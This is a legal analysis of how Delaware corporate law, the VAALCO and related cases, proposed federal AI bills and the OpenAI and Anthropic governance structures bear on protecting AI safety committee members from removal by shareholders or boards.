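# Can the law protect members of a company's AI safety committee from removal by shareholders?

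## Who can remove a member of a safety committee

A safety committee is a body inside an AI developer that oversees the training and release of models and may delay or stop either. OpenAI and Anthropic already have bodies that do some of this work, and a law could require every large developer to have one. A committee's ability to resist the company's owners depends on who can remove its members. State corporate law decides this for most large American companies. Many of them are incorporated in Delaware, which generally lets a majority of shareholders remove a director without giving a reason (section 141(k) of its corporation statute).

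Suppose a Delaware AI developer finishes training a model, and the three members of its safety committee vote to delay the release until testers have further tested its hacking skills. The company's founder holds 60% of the shareholder votes. A competitor is about to release its own model, she thinks the committee is being timid, and she wants all three members gone within the week. The steps she must take to remove them depend on which posts they hold.

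A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board has delegated part of its work. The board chooses the committee's members and can normally remove one by majority vote. A removed member is still a director, with a vote at board meetings and a right to see the company's records. The founder has no vote on the removal as a shareholder, so she has to get the board to act, which may be easy if her votes elected all the directors.

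Removing a director from the board is normally the shareholders' decision. The founder, with 60% of the votes, can do it at a meeting, or by signing a written consent without a meeting unless the company's charter prohibits that. Only directors can sit on a board committee, so a member who loses the board seat also loses the committee seat. If the other directors side with the committee, the founder can replace them too and let the new board choose a new committee.

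To be effective, a law would have to address both removal from the committee by the board and removal as a director by the shareholders. Shareholders could still end the directorship of someone the board was forbidden to drop from the committee, and if the law protected only the directorship, the board could move a troublesome member to the executive pay committee. Even with both protections in place, the board might still dissolve the safety committee, add enough friendlier members to outvote the existing ones, or reduce its mandate to giving advice, so the law would have to restrict those actions as well.

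Some members might not be directors. They could include the developer's head of safety research, or a virologist on a consulting contract. Shareholders do not vote on these members, but the chief executive or the board can end their jobs or contracts. In nearly every American state employment is "at will", which means that the employer can end it at any time for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid. Whoever in the company gave such a committee authority to stop a release can also take that authority back. Members who are not directors are the easiest to dismiss, but they may also be the easiest to protect, because employment law already forbids some reasons for dismissal and a legislature could add another.

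### Fixed terms and for-cause protection

Proposals to protect overseers usually combine a fixed term with for-cause protection. A fixed term is a set period of service, after which the company may replace the person without needing a reason. For-cause protection means the company may remove the person during the term only on stated grounds, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Removal without cause means ending someone's service early without needing a reason.

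A four-year term alone would not stop the founder from removing the three members in their first week, because it only sets the date when their service would end anyway. If they had for-cause protection but served the one-year term that most directors serve, she could wait for the next annual meeting, which might be only two months away, and elect other people without formally removing anyone. For-cause protection with no term would be too strong, because it would keep a member with poor judgement in the post for life unless he did something wrong. The members therefore need both for-cause protection, so that the founder has to wait for their terms to end, and a fixed term, which determines how long she waits. Even then, a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please her near the end of the term, which is an argument for non-renewable terms.

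The protection also depends on what counts as "cause" and who decides. Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and the founder could argue that blocking a profitable release on thin evidence neglects those duties. If she or a board loyal to her also judges that charge, she can remove the member just by putting it in a letter. An effective clause would have to state that a good-faith decision to delay a model is not cause, and leave the judgement to somebody else, most likely a court. The remedy matters as well, because reinstatement returns a wrongly removed member to the post, while compensation leaves the founder's replacements in charge of the release. Reinstatement can also fail if it comes slowly, since a member who wins after a year of litigation returns long after the model was released.

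The argument for these protections is that a committee member may not say no if the owner can dismiss them for it. Most of the damage would happen before any dismissal and would be hard to see from outside, because a run of unanimous approvals could mean either that the models were safe or that the committee was frightened. Shareholders are also poor judges of the risk, because limited liability caps their loss at what they invested. If a model helped someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

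The worry about such protection is that a committee member nobody can remove is not accountable to anyone. Committees make mistakes, and a mistaken delay can let a rival, perhaps a less careful one, overtake the company. A member can be stubborn or lack the skill the job needs without doing anything a court would call misconduct. The power to remove directors is shareholders' main check on the people who run their company, and a rule that allows removal only for cause takes that power away when shareholders most want to use it.

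A term of moderate length answers much of this objection, because the owners can choose new members on a known date. But in a market where a six-month delay could ruin a company, the right to choose new members in two years' time would help the owners little. How far to protect members therefore depends on how often a protected committee would block a safe model, compared with how often an unprotected committee would approve a dangerous model, and there is little experience to base either estimate on.

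### Which legislature could act

The simplest change would be for Delaware to amend its removal rule. It has reason to hesitate, because a large share of its revenue comes from companies that incorporate there, and a controlling shareholder who disliked the change could try to reincorporate the company in Nevada or Texas. Another state, such as California, could pass a law for developers that operate there. Congress could also act, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster on technology after elections in which Democrats flipped six governorships.

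A state other than Delaware that tried to protect committee members would run into the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. The doctrine exists because a company with shareholders in fifty states could hardly run an election if each state had its own rule on whom they may elect and remove. If California gave the three committee members four-year terms and allowed their removal only for cause, the founder would argue that removing a director is an internal matter to which only Delaware's law applies, and a Delaware court would probably be receptive. California would reply that it was regulating a dangerous activity and that the committee was a safety device. The doctrine applies less strongly to members who are employees or outside experts, because the law of the place where people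 work usually governs their employment.

Congress can overcome this obstacle through preemption, in which a valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. A federal statute that protected committee members from removal without cause would override Delaware's rule for every company it covered. Preemption can also remove protections that a state has granted. The main example before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models. Section 9 would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

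The tenure of directors is not on that list, so a state law on safety committees would probably survive unless it also made the committee publish its findings or admit outside auditors. Delaware's general removal rule is safer still, because section 9 exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. A broader companion provision could be more dangerous to a state's committee law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes this provision, which appeared in the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act came. It would displace state laws on how developers build models, and would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. A state law that let a committee halt a training run looks much like a law of that kind.

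### The White House Accord and the federal bills

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration had just adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI. Republic World, in *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, and the Indian news agency IANS quoted the short text at length. Each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. It also commits to an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the team and the auditor or evaluator, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

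The quoted text does not address removal. It sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal, and it doesn't say who appoints the members or what makes them independent. It also gives the committee no express power to stop a release, though a duty to see problems fixed might imply one. Since this is a committee of the board, its members are directors, and the founder can still try to remove them either through the board or by bypassing it.

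The accord would not help the three members in court either, because it is voluntary. The National Law Review, in *Trump's AI Accord*, noted that it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The signatories did write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." If Congress copied the committee clause unchanged, every covered company would need a committee, but Delaware's removal rule would still apply to its members, because nothing in the clause conflicts with that rule.

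As of December 2026, no law protecting safety committee members from removal is close to passing. The FRONTIER Act requires no safety committee, sets no term for any overseer inside a company and protects nobody from removal. It requires large developers only to have "internal governance practices" that ensure they carry out their own published risk plans. An outside auditor would have to assess, among other things, how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for the plan. The auditor could criticise a company that had just dismissed its head of safety, but could not reinstate that person.

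The bill offers one possible way to protect committee members. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the risk plans, and these requirements must cover internal governance. The Under Secretary could try to use them to make companies have protected committees. The founder would argue that three words about governance are a weak basis for overriding state law on the removal of directors, and she would probably win.

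The bill would put the power to stop a model outside the company. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Shareholders cannot dismiss the Secretary, though the president can. The verification organisation is easier to remove, because the developer hires it and the bill does not prohibit replacing it with a more accommodating licensed organisation, although regulations might add such a rule. OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, as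 CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the bill's main duties as testing, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular review by registered outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. Neither that summary nor the Reuters account in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions a board committee or any rule on tenure. The closest provision is the whistleblower clause, which might cover a committee member whom the company dismissed for reporting a danger, but a court might not treat a vote to delay a release the same way.

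Press accounts of four other federal proposals don't mention a safety committee. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the means to shut their systems down, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable care, according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan carried as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). MeriTalk reported that a framework Senator Maria Cantwell published on 7 October relies on federal standards, testing and independent audits. Press summaries can omit clauses, so it is certain only that the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention a safety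 committee. The full text of another bill could still include a committee rule. One such bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which three Democratic senators introduced, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

The drafting will continue in any case. Unpassed bills lapse in early January 2027, when the new Congress elected in November takes office with Democratic majorities in both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects those majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Trump, whose signature a bill would normally need, said in September that existing powers give the government adequate tools.

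## A Delaware court strikes down for-cause protection: VAALCO Energy

VAALCO Energy was a Houston oil and gas producer incorporated in Delaware. Its charter let shareholders remove directors only for cause, which is the protection members of a safety committee would want. In December 2015 a Delaware judge held that the clause was invalid, and a similar clause in an AI developer's charter would be invalid for the same reason.

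The clause was once lawful because VAALCO had a classified board, in which directors sit in groups, usually three, and shareholders elect one group each year. In 2008 institutional investors began pressing the company to elect every director annually, and it gave in. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* dates the charter amendment to 2009. Reder and Meyers's *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly-Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* places the shareholder vote at the 2010 annual meeting, from which all directors served one-year terms. VAALCO did not change the for-cause clause in its charter or a matching clause in its bylaws. Its lawyers had used the standard wording for companies giving up a classified board.

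By September 2015 VAALCO's shares had lost nearly 80% of their value in twelve months. Investors with about 11% of the shares, known as Group 42, set out to replace four of the seven directors, enough to control the board, and began collecting written consents from other shareholders. The board announced that any removal without cause would be void. According to Cadwalader's *M&A Update* (2016), a shareholder called the Vladimir Gusinsky Living Trust then sued in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, to strike out the for-cause clauses.

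### Section 141(k), clause by clause

The case depended on section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation statute, which the legislature added in 1974. Before then, the statute had no rule on who could remove a director, and courts had disagreed about whether shareholders needed cause to remove one.

Under the general rule in the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors may remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause". This means a majority of all those shares, not just of the votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting against removal.

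The rule has an exception for classified boards. Shareholders may remove a director on a classified board only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause. The main textual argument against VAALCO was that the legislature let charters change this exception but did not say they could change the general rule.

Another exception applies to companies with cumulative voting, which gives shareholders one vote per share for each open seat and lets them give all their votes to one candidate. Shareholders removing only part of the board cannot remove a director without cause if the votes against removal would be enough to elect that director cumulatively. In an election for nine seats, just over a tenth of the shares is enough to elect one person, because ten candidates cannot each have more than a tenth of the votes. Investors with 11% could therefore keep one safety-minded director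 on the board even if every other shareholder wanted the director removed. If shareholders elected the nine directors in classes of three, the investors would need just over a quarter. With a single class, the majority could get round the exception by removing all nine directors, but the investors could then use their votes to re-elect theirs.

The subsection ends with a rule for class-elected directors, whom the holders of one class of shares elect separately. Only those holders can remove such a director without cause. The rule covers only removal without cause, so all the shareholders voting together can probably still remove the director for cause.

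Directors cannot remove a fellow director on any ground. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes a 2010 case, Kurtz v. Holbrook, in which the court struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board, because the bylaw conflicted with section 141(k). The Court of Chancery can remove a director, but only after a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or a judgment that the director was disloyal to the company, according to *Avoiding Tripwires*, a 2026 guide by the law firm Thompson Hine.

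### The ruling and the cases around it

In *In re VAALCO Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2015, transcript), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled at the end of the hearing that shareholders could remove VAALCO's directors without giving a reason. Although he saw nothing wrong in theory with combining annual elections and for-cause protection, the statute lets shareholders remove directors without cause unless the company has a classified board or cumulative voting, and VAALCO had neither. The charter's for-cause clause contradicted the statute and was therefore invalid.

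VAALCO's best argument came from section 141(d), which allows a company to divide its directors into "1, 2 or 3 classes". Its lawyers argued that a board with only one class was therefore still a classified board. Laster called this "somewhat oxymoronic". He thought the legislature had chosen those words to make clear that directors elected by a special class of shares did not form an extra class of directors. VAALCO had also asked its shareholders to declassify the board, not to approve a classified board with one class, and they had agreed. Laster left open what would happen if a company openly asked for a one-class board with for-cause protection, but he had already rejected the reading of section 141(d) that such a company would need.

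The company also pointed out that about 175 other public companies had similar clauses. Laster replied that other companies' use of the clauses was not a good argument for them. He said these companies made up less than 5% of public companies and had "wacky provisions" because people hadn't read the statute.

The court declared the clauses invalid but did not order anyone off the board. VAALCO did not appeal, and two days after the ruling it settled with Group 42. Two directors resigned, and the company agreed to replace them with one person chosen by Group 42 and one acceptable to both sides. Shareholders' lawyers then began writing to the other 175 companies, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016), and Jones Day soon counted at least eight lawsuits in four states.

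Laster had support from an earlier case about Reliance Training Network, a small maker of educational broadcasts. The company's charter named seven directors, including two of its founders, Christine Rohe and Constance Rohe Saxman. The other founder and an outside investor accused the two women of spending company money on themselves and voted them off the board. The women argued that the charter guaranteed their seats until the investor's shares were due for repayment. In *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network, Inc*, Strine (2000) rejected this argument. He held that a charter can choose directors only for an initial period, and that shareholders' right to remove members of an unclassified board is "a fundamental element of stockholder authority". A developer could not protect its safety committee just by naming the members in its charter.

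The bylaws of Nutrisystem, a diet company, required a two-thirds vote to remove a director. Its lawyers argued that companies could set a higher threshold because section 141(k) states that shareholders "may" remove directors by majority. The court rejected this argument in 2017, as Potter Anderson's *Frechter v. Zier* explains, because "may" lets shareholders choose whether to use the power but does not let the company take it away. The case concerned a bylaw, though, and another section of the statute lets a charter set higher voting thresholds. Wolf and Solum's *Director Removal Without Cause* suggested after VAALCO that a charter clause of this kind might survive. If it did, a two-thirds requirement would stop the founder with 60% of the votes from removing directors, even though they had no for-cause protection.

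Section 141(k) still had the same rule and exceptions in August 2026, and Thompson Hine cites VAALCO as current law. The Delaware Supreme Court changed a related doctrine in January 2026, in *Moelis*. As LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) explains, the Court of Chancery now asks whether a company could hypothetically have achieved the same result lawfully. If it could, its act is only voidable, which means a court can set it aside, but defences such as a long delay in suing may save it. A developer could argue that its for-cause clause is only voidable because it could have used a classified board. Laster rejected a similar argument in 2015, holding that VAALCO could not rely on a lawful option it had not used. Even if the argument now succeeded, a founder who sued promptly could probably still defeat the clause.

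### What counts as cause

Members of a classified board have for-cause protection, but the statute doesn't define cause. Strine quoted a legal treatise whose list of causes includes gross misconduct or neglect, taking company funds, failing to make full disclosure, incompetency and "gross inefficiency". The last two are worrying for a safety committee, because an owner who wants to move quickly might call a careful reviewer inefficient.

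The leading case on the subject came from a fight for control of Loew's, which owned the MGM film studio. In 1957 the president of Loew's, Joseph Vogel, called a shareholders' meeting to remove two directors, Joseph Tomlinson and Stanley Meyer. He accused them of refusing to cooperate with his plans, trying to take over the company and harassing its staff. He wrote that they had moved into the company's building with lawyers and accountants and demanded records going back up to twenty years.

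Seitz (1957), in *Campbell v. Loew's, Incorporated*, held that shareholders have an inherent power to remove a director for cause, since otherwise they could not remove one who was passing trade secrets to a competitor. He left open whether a charter or bylaw could take that power away. In his view, a planned campaign of harassment could be cause, but wanting control of the company or failing to cooperate was not. Directors are entitled to examine records and ask questions, but Seitz thought they could do this to the point of being "deliberately obstructive" and a real burden on the company.

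A committee member who refuses in good faith to approve a model should therefore be safe in most cases. Suppose testers found that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the member voted to wait for a fix. The founder could call that uncooperative, but Seitz held that a lack of cooperation is not enough to show cause. The founder would have a stronger case against a member who asked for a fourth round of tests after three clean ones and would not explain what result would satisfy him. She could call this obstruction, and a court would have to decide whether he was being careful or determined to block every release. None of these Delaware cases involved a refusal on safety grounds, so a member could not be sure of winning.

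The accused director is entitled to specific charges, adequate notice and a chance to answer before the shareholders vote. At Loew's, Vogel's letter asking some 26,000 shareholders for their proxies (authorisations to vote on their behalf) had included only his own accusations. Seitz barred the company from counting those proxies towards the removal. The directors' defence had to reach shareholders, at the company's expense, no later than the first request for proxies. This would protect a committee member most at a company with many shareholders. It would help less against the founder with 60%, who can read the defence and still vote for removal.

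Shareholders vote on the charges first, but a director who believes the removal was unlawful can then ask the Court of Chancery for reinstatement. Seitz was willing to examine before the vote whether the charges, if true, would amount to cause, but he left the evidence for later proceedings. A founder who wrote "harassment" in her letter could therefore probably get as far as a vote. In Rohe the court refused to block the shareholders' meeting, reasoning that a quick decision afterwards could repair any harm, and it ruled eleven weeks after the vote. It also ordered the company to warn the founders before taking any action that would have needed the agreement of at least one of them. Without a similar order, a developer could release the model before the court ruled.

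Courts do sometimes order reinstatement. Thompson Hine describes Dalby v. Kastner, an August 2025 decision that undid a removal because the board had hidden how much management and the company's lawyers had done to bring it about. That reasoning would not help a director on an annually elected board whom a founder openly removed for blocking a release.

### What Delaware already permits

A developer can already protect its safety committee in several ways. The simplest is a classified board, which gives directors terms of up to three years and, unless the charter provides otherwise, for-cause protection. This protection is stronger if the charter creates the classes, because shareholders can repeal a bylaw by themselves. If only a bylaw created the classes, the founder could repeal it and then remove the directors without cause. Amending the charter is harder for her because the board must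 propose the amendment before shareholders vote.

Even the charter does not guarantee a full term, because the board and the majority shareholder can agree to end for-cause protection partway through it. Alfred Roven, a director of Citadel Holding, had two years left when his board asked shareholders to abolish its classes and remove all the directors. He claimed a right to finish the three years for which shareholders had elected him. Moore (1988) rejected that claim in *Roven v. Cotter*, because every director takes office knowing that the company can change its charter and bylaws.

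Class-elected directors have stronger protection. Under section 141(d), a charter can let the holders of one class of shares elect directors and can set those directors' terms and voting powers. A developer could issue a special share to a charity or a university and let it elect the three members of the safety committee. This would resemble Anthropic's use of a separate share class. The special share's holder could remove the members without cause at any time, but the founder could not, however many ordinary shares she held. Normally, she also could not take away the special share's rights without the holder's consent.

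The charter could also give these directors extra votes. If three of them had three votes each on a nine-member board, they would have nine of the fifteen votes and could not lose a vote about the committee. The charter could limit the extra votes to that subject, so that these directors did not control the board's other decisions.

Section 141(c) reserves board committees for directors, so a developer that wanted to give outside experts a real veto would have to rely on section 141(a), which puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and lets the charter give the board's powers to other people. Section 141(k) covers only directors, so the charter could then set its own terms and grounds for removing the experts.

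Such a panel is now more likely to be valid, though nobody could be sure. LexBlog reports that the Court of Chancery now reads Moelis as rejecting the idea that some core powers must always stay with the board, whatever the charter provides. According to LexBlog, the court also reads Moelis as rejecting a milder version, under which outsiders could hold those powers only if they took on directors' duties to the company and its shareholders.

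### Nine directors and a hostile majority

Suppose a developer has nine directors in three classes, and its charter fixes both the classes and the number of seats. The safety committee's three members belong to the class that shareholders have just elected. An investor who wants faster releases then buys 51% of the shares. None of the directors supports him, and he has no grounds to remove any of them for cause.

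| | Investor's directors | Other directors | The safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys 51% | 0 | 9 | Continues, with the board's support |
| First annual meeting | 3 | 6 | Continues if the six stay united |
| Second annual meeting | 6 | 3 | The new majority can dissolve it |
| Third annual meeting | 9 | 0 | Its members lose their board seats |

The members have three-year terms, but the committee is safe only until the second annual meeting. The investor's six directors can then dissolve it, replace its members or add four colleagues to outvote them. The three members would remain directors but could no longer stop a release. They might also lose their seats before the third year, because under Roven the six could propose abolishing the classes and the investor could approve the change with his 51%. The charter could prevent this by requiring, for example, a two-thirds shareholder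 vote to abolish the classes.

Reder and Meyers note that a company may leave up to 13 months between annual meetings. An investor who bought shares just after one meeting might therefore wait more than two years to control the board. If he bought them just before a meeting, he could have three directors within weeks and six about a year later.

The charter must fix the number of directors. If the bylaws set the number, the investor might be able to raise it from nine to nineteen and elect ten new directors without waiting. Vogel proposed a similar increase at Loew's, from thirteen to nineteen, and Seitz held that shareholders could fill new seats between annual meetings. Under section 141(b), once the charter fixes the number, only a charter amendment can change it.

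A classified board delays only somebody who doesn't yet control it. The founder with 60% of the votes probably chose all nine directors. If five of them side with her when the committee blocks a model, they can dissolve the committee the same day, unless the charter or some other law forbids it. The for-cause protection in section 141(k) wouldn't apply, because no director would have lost a seat on the board.

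### The cost of limiting removal

Economists have studied classified boards mainly because they make hostile takeovers difficult. A bidder usually has to win two annual elections, and few bidders will keep an offer open that long. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, examined hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. No bidder in their sample used elections to defeat a classified board that it could not get round by adding seats or removing directors without cause. Having such a board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%, and they estimated that it lowered shareholders' returns by 8 to 10% in the nine months after the bid.

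The effect of classified boards on companies that nobody is trying to buy is less clear. *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) found that companies with classified boards had lower market values relative to their assets, especially when the charter created the classes. But badly run companies may be the most eager to keep such boards. *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Cohen and Wang, 2013) used two 2010 court rulings about Airgas, an industrial gas company, to test whether classified boards cause lower values. The Court of Chancery weakened some classified boards, and the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling several weeks later. Share prices at the affected companies moved as they would if investors thought classified boards reduced value. *Do Staggered Boards Harm Shareholders?* (Amihud and Stoyanov, 2017) found that this result was no longer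 statistically significant after a few very small companies were excluded.

*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) followed companies as they adopted or dropped classified boards between 1978 and 2015. It found no evidence that the boards reduced value overall, and some evidence that they raised it at innovative companies, perhaps because managers could commit to long projects. That is encouraging for AI developers, which spend heavily on research. Protecting three directors out of nine should also cost shareholders less than protecting a whole board, because they could still replace the other six every year. But these studies measured ordinary business performance, and a classified board does not have the power to stop a company's main product, so they don't estimate what a mistaken six-month delay would cost.

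### What a Delaware amendment would need to say

Delaware could start by adding a third exception to section 141(k) that lets shareholders remove a director serving on a legally required safety committee only for cause. The charter should not be able to override this exception, or a founder could opt out when setting up the company. The exception should also protect members from later charter amendments, a protection Roven did not have.

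The amendment would also have to set a fixed term, and four years would outlast the two annual meetings in the nine-director example. Its definition of cause should include neglecting the work and leaking secrets but exclude good-faith delays and refusals, even mistaken ones. To avoid the eleven-week gap in Rohe, the Court of Chancery should decide whether cause exists before a removal takes effect, with a deadline of perhaps thirty days, and the member should keep voting until it rules.

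A further change to section 141(c) would stop the board from dissolving, packing or weakening the committee, or reassigning its members, during their terms. If the legislature wanted outside experts to serve as full members, it would also have to authorize this and give them the same protection.

The amendment could cover existing companies as well as new ones. Moore pointed out that changes to Delaware's corporation statute automatically become part of every company's charter, though shareholders might still raise constitutional objections. The harder problem is that a developer could leave Delaware if its board and a majority of its shareholders agreed, much as Reliance Training Network moved from Texas to Delaware by merging with a subsidiary. The amendment would therefore need to require the safety committee's consent to any move that ended its members' protection.

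## The safety committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, both Delaware companies, have largely protected their safety overseers from removal by an ordinary shareholder vote under existing law. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit that also chooses the company's directors. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the board. If the founder with 60% of the ordinary votes ran either company, she could not remove its safety committee just by calling a shareholders' meeting. She would have to persuade whoever holds the power of removal, which can generally be used without a reason.

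### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the subsidiary had no vote on the nonprofit's board, which controlled both organizations. In November 2023 the board consisted of three founders, Sam Altman (also chief executive), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. *Non-profit motives* explains that the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove a director. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed Altman as both chief executive and director.

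Although no investor could overrule OpenAI's board, pressure from employees reversed its decision to remove Altman as chief executive. More than 90% of employees demanded his return and the board's resignation, and threatened to leave together for Microsoft, according to LegalTech News (2024). Altman was reinstated within days, and D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep his seat.

The directors who left had about as much legal protection from shareholders as a company can give. For-cause protection and a fixed term would not have helped, because the directors gave up their seats to end the crisis and were not removed. A law that stops shareholders from voting out a committee member can't stop engineers from resigning. A committee that delays one model and explains why would probably provoke less anger than a board that dismissed a popular chief executive and said little about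 its reasons. But a developer's staff often own shares in it, so they too may lose money from a long delay.

### The 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business but kept a stake in it and given money to good causes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general also legally represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In October 2025, after months of negotiation, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a different plan.

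Their terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a parallel Delaware statement, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the company, OpenAI Group. These Class N shares give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

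The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases models, and it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Because the company is a separate legal entity, the agreements also required it to sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published that contract.

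On safety and security matters, the company's charter requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The founder therefore cannot argue, as a founder could at another company, that a director who blocks a profitable release neglects a duty to shareholders.

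The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post when the restructuring took effect. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the same information as its directors. The memorandum has no such rule for the other members, who can all be directors of the company. It would not prevent the nonprofit's board from appointing Altman, who served on the committee from its creation by OpenAI in May 2024 until that September.

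### Who can remove a member of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's nonprofit has no shares and therefore no shareholders. Its original bylaws, which took effect in January 2016 and were filed with California in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), make its directors its only voting members. They elect the board each year and can remove any director "with or without cause". A majority of them can do this by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or notifying the director. A majority of the directors in office can also choose any method for removing committee members.

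Under those rules, five of the eight directors listed in OpenAI's *Our structure* after the restructuring could have removed Kolter from the committee or from the board. The 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven, so they must have changed since, and a later version may have tightened the rule on removal. But the board still acted by majority in 2023, and the memorandum adds no protection. It doesn't set a term for committee members, limit the grounds for removing them or give them a right to a hearing.

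When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, it named four members: Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All four were still on the nonprofit's board after the restructuring. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sat on the company's board. They would have lost their committee seats if they had lost their seats on the nonprofit's board, but not if they had lost only their company seats.

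Shareholders in the company can affect only seats on the company's board. Normally, only the holder of Class N shares could remove without cause the directors it elects. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says that OpenAI's charter also gives other shareholders a role in removing them. A two-thirds vote can remove a company director, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

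At the restructuring, the nonprofit held 26% of OpenAI's shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed removing a director, about nine in ten of the other votes would have had to support the removal, so Microsoft could have blocked it by also voting against it. Even with enough votes, shareholders could have removed only two of the seven directors in a year, and the nonprofit would have chosen their successors.

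The attorneys general might not hear of a committee member's removal until afterwards. The memorandum requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but doesn't say how far in advance. It requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to any of four other events: a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Dismissing a member is not on that list. The Delaware summary mentions notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which probably refers to Delaware's version of the same list, though it might cover the sudden dismissal of the chair.

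A board that wanted a more compliant committee would therefore do better to replace its members than to reduce its powers. Weakening the committee's right to halt a release would alert California in advance, but replacing three members would not, even if the new majority never used that right.

The attorneys general could still act after a removal. The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public, and dismissing Kolter to speed up a profitable release would arguably breach them. California could take a dispute about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and either attorney general could bring a case under charity law. Either would find it hard to win, because the directors would say they had lost confidence in Kolter's judgement, and the state would have to prove that the real reason was money. The memorandum does not provide for reinstatement,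 and Kolter could not enforce it himself because he is not a party to it.

OpenAI could fix much of this without new legislation. Section 141(j) of Delaware's corporation statute lets the charter of a corporation without shares depart from the usual rules about its board. So the nonprofit could probably give committee members fixed terms and for-cause protection in its charter, and avoid the problem that invalidated VAALCO's clause. The attorneys general could have asked for these protections in 2025.

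### How the committee has worked

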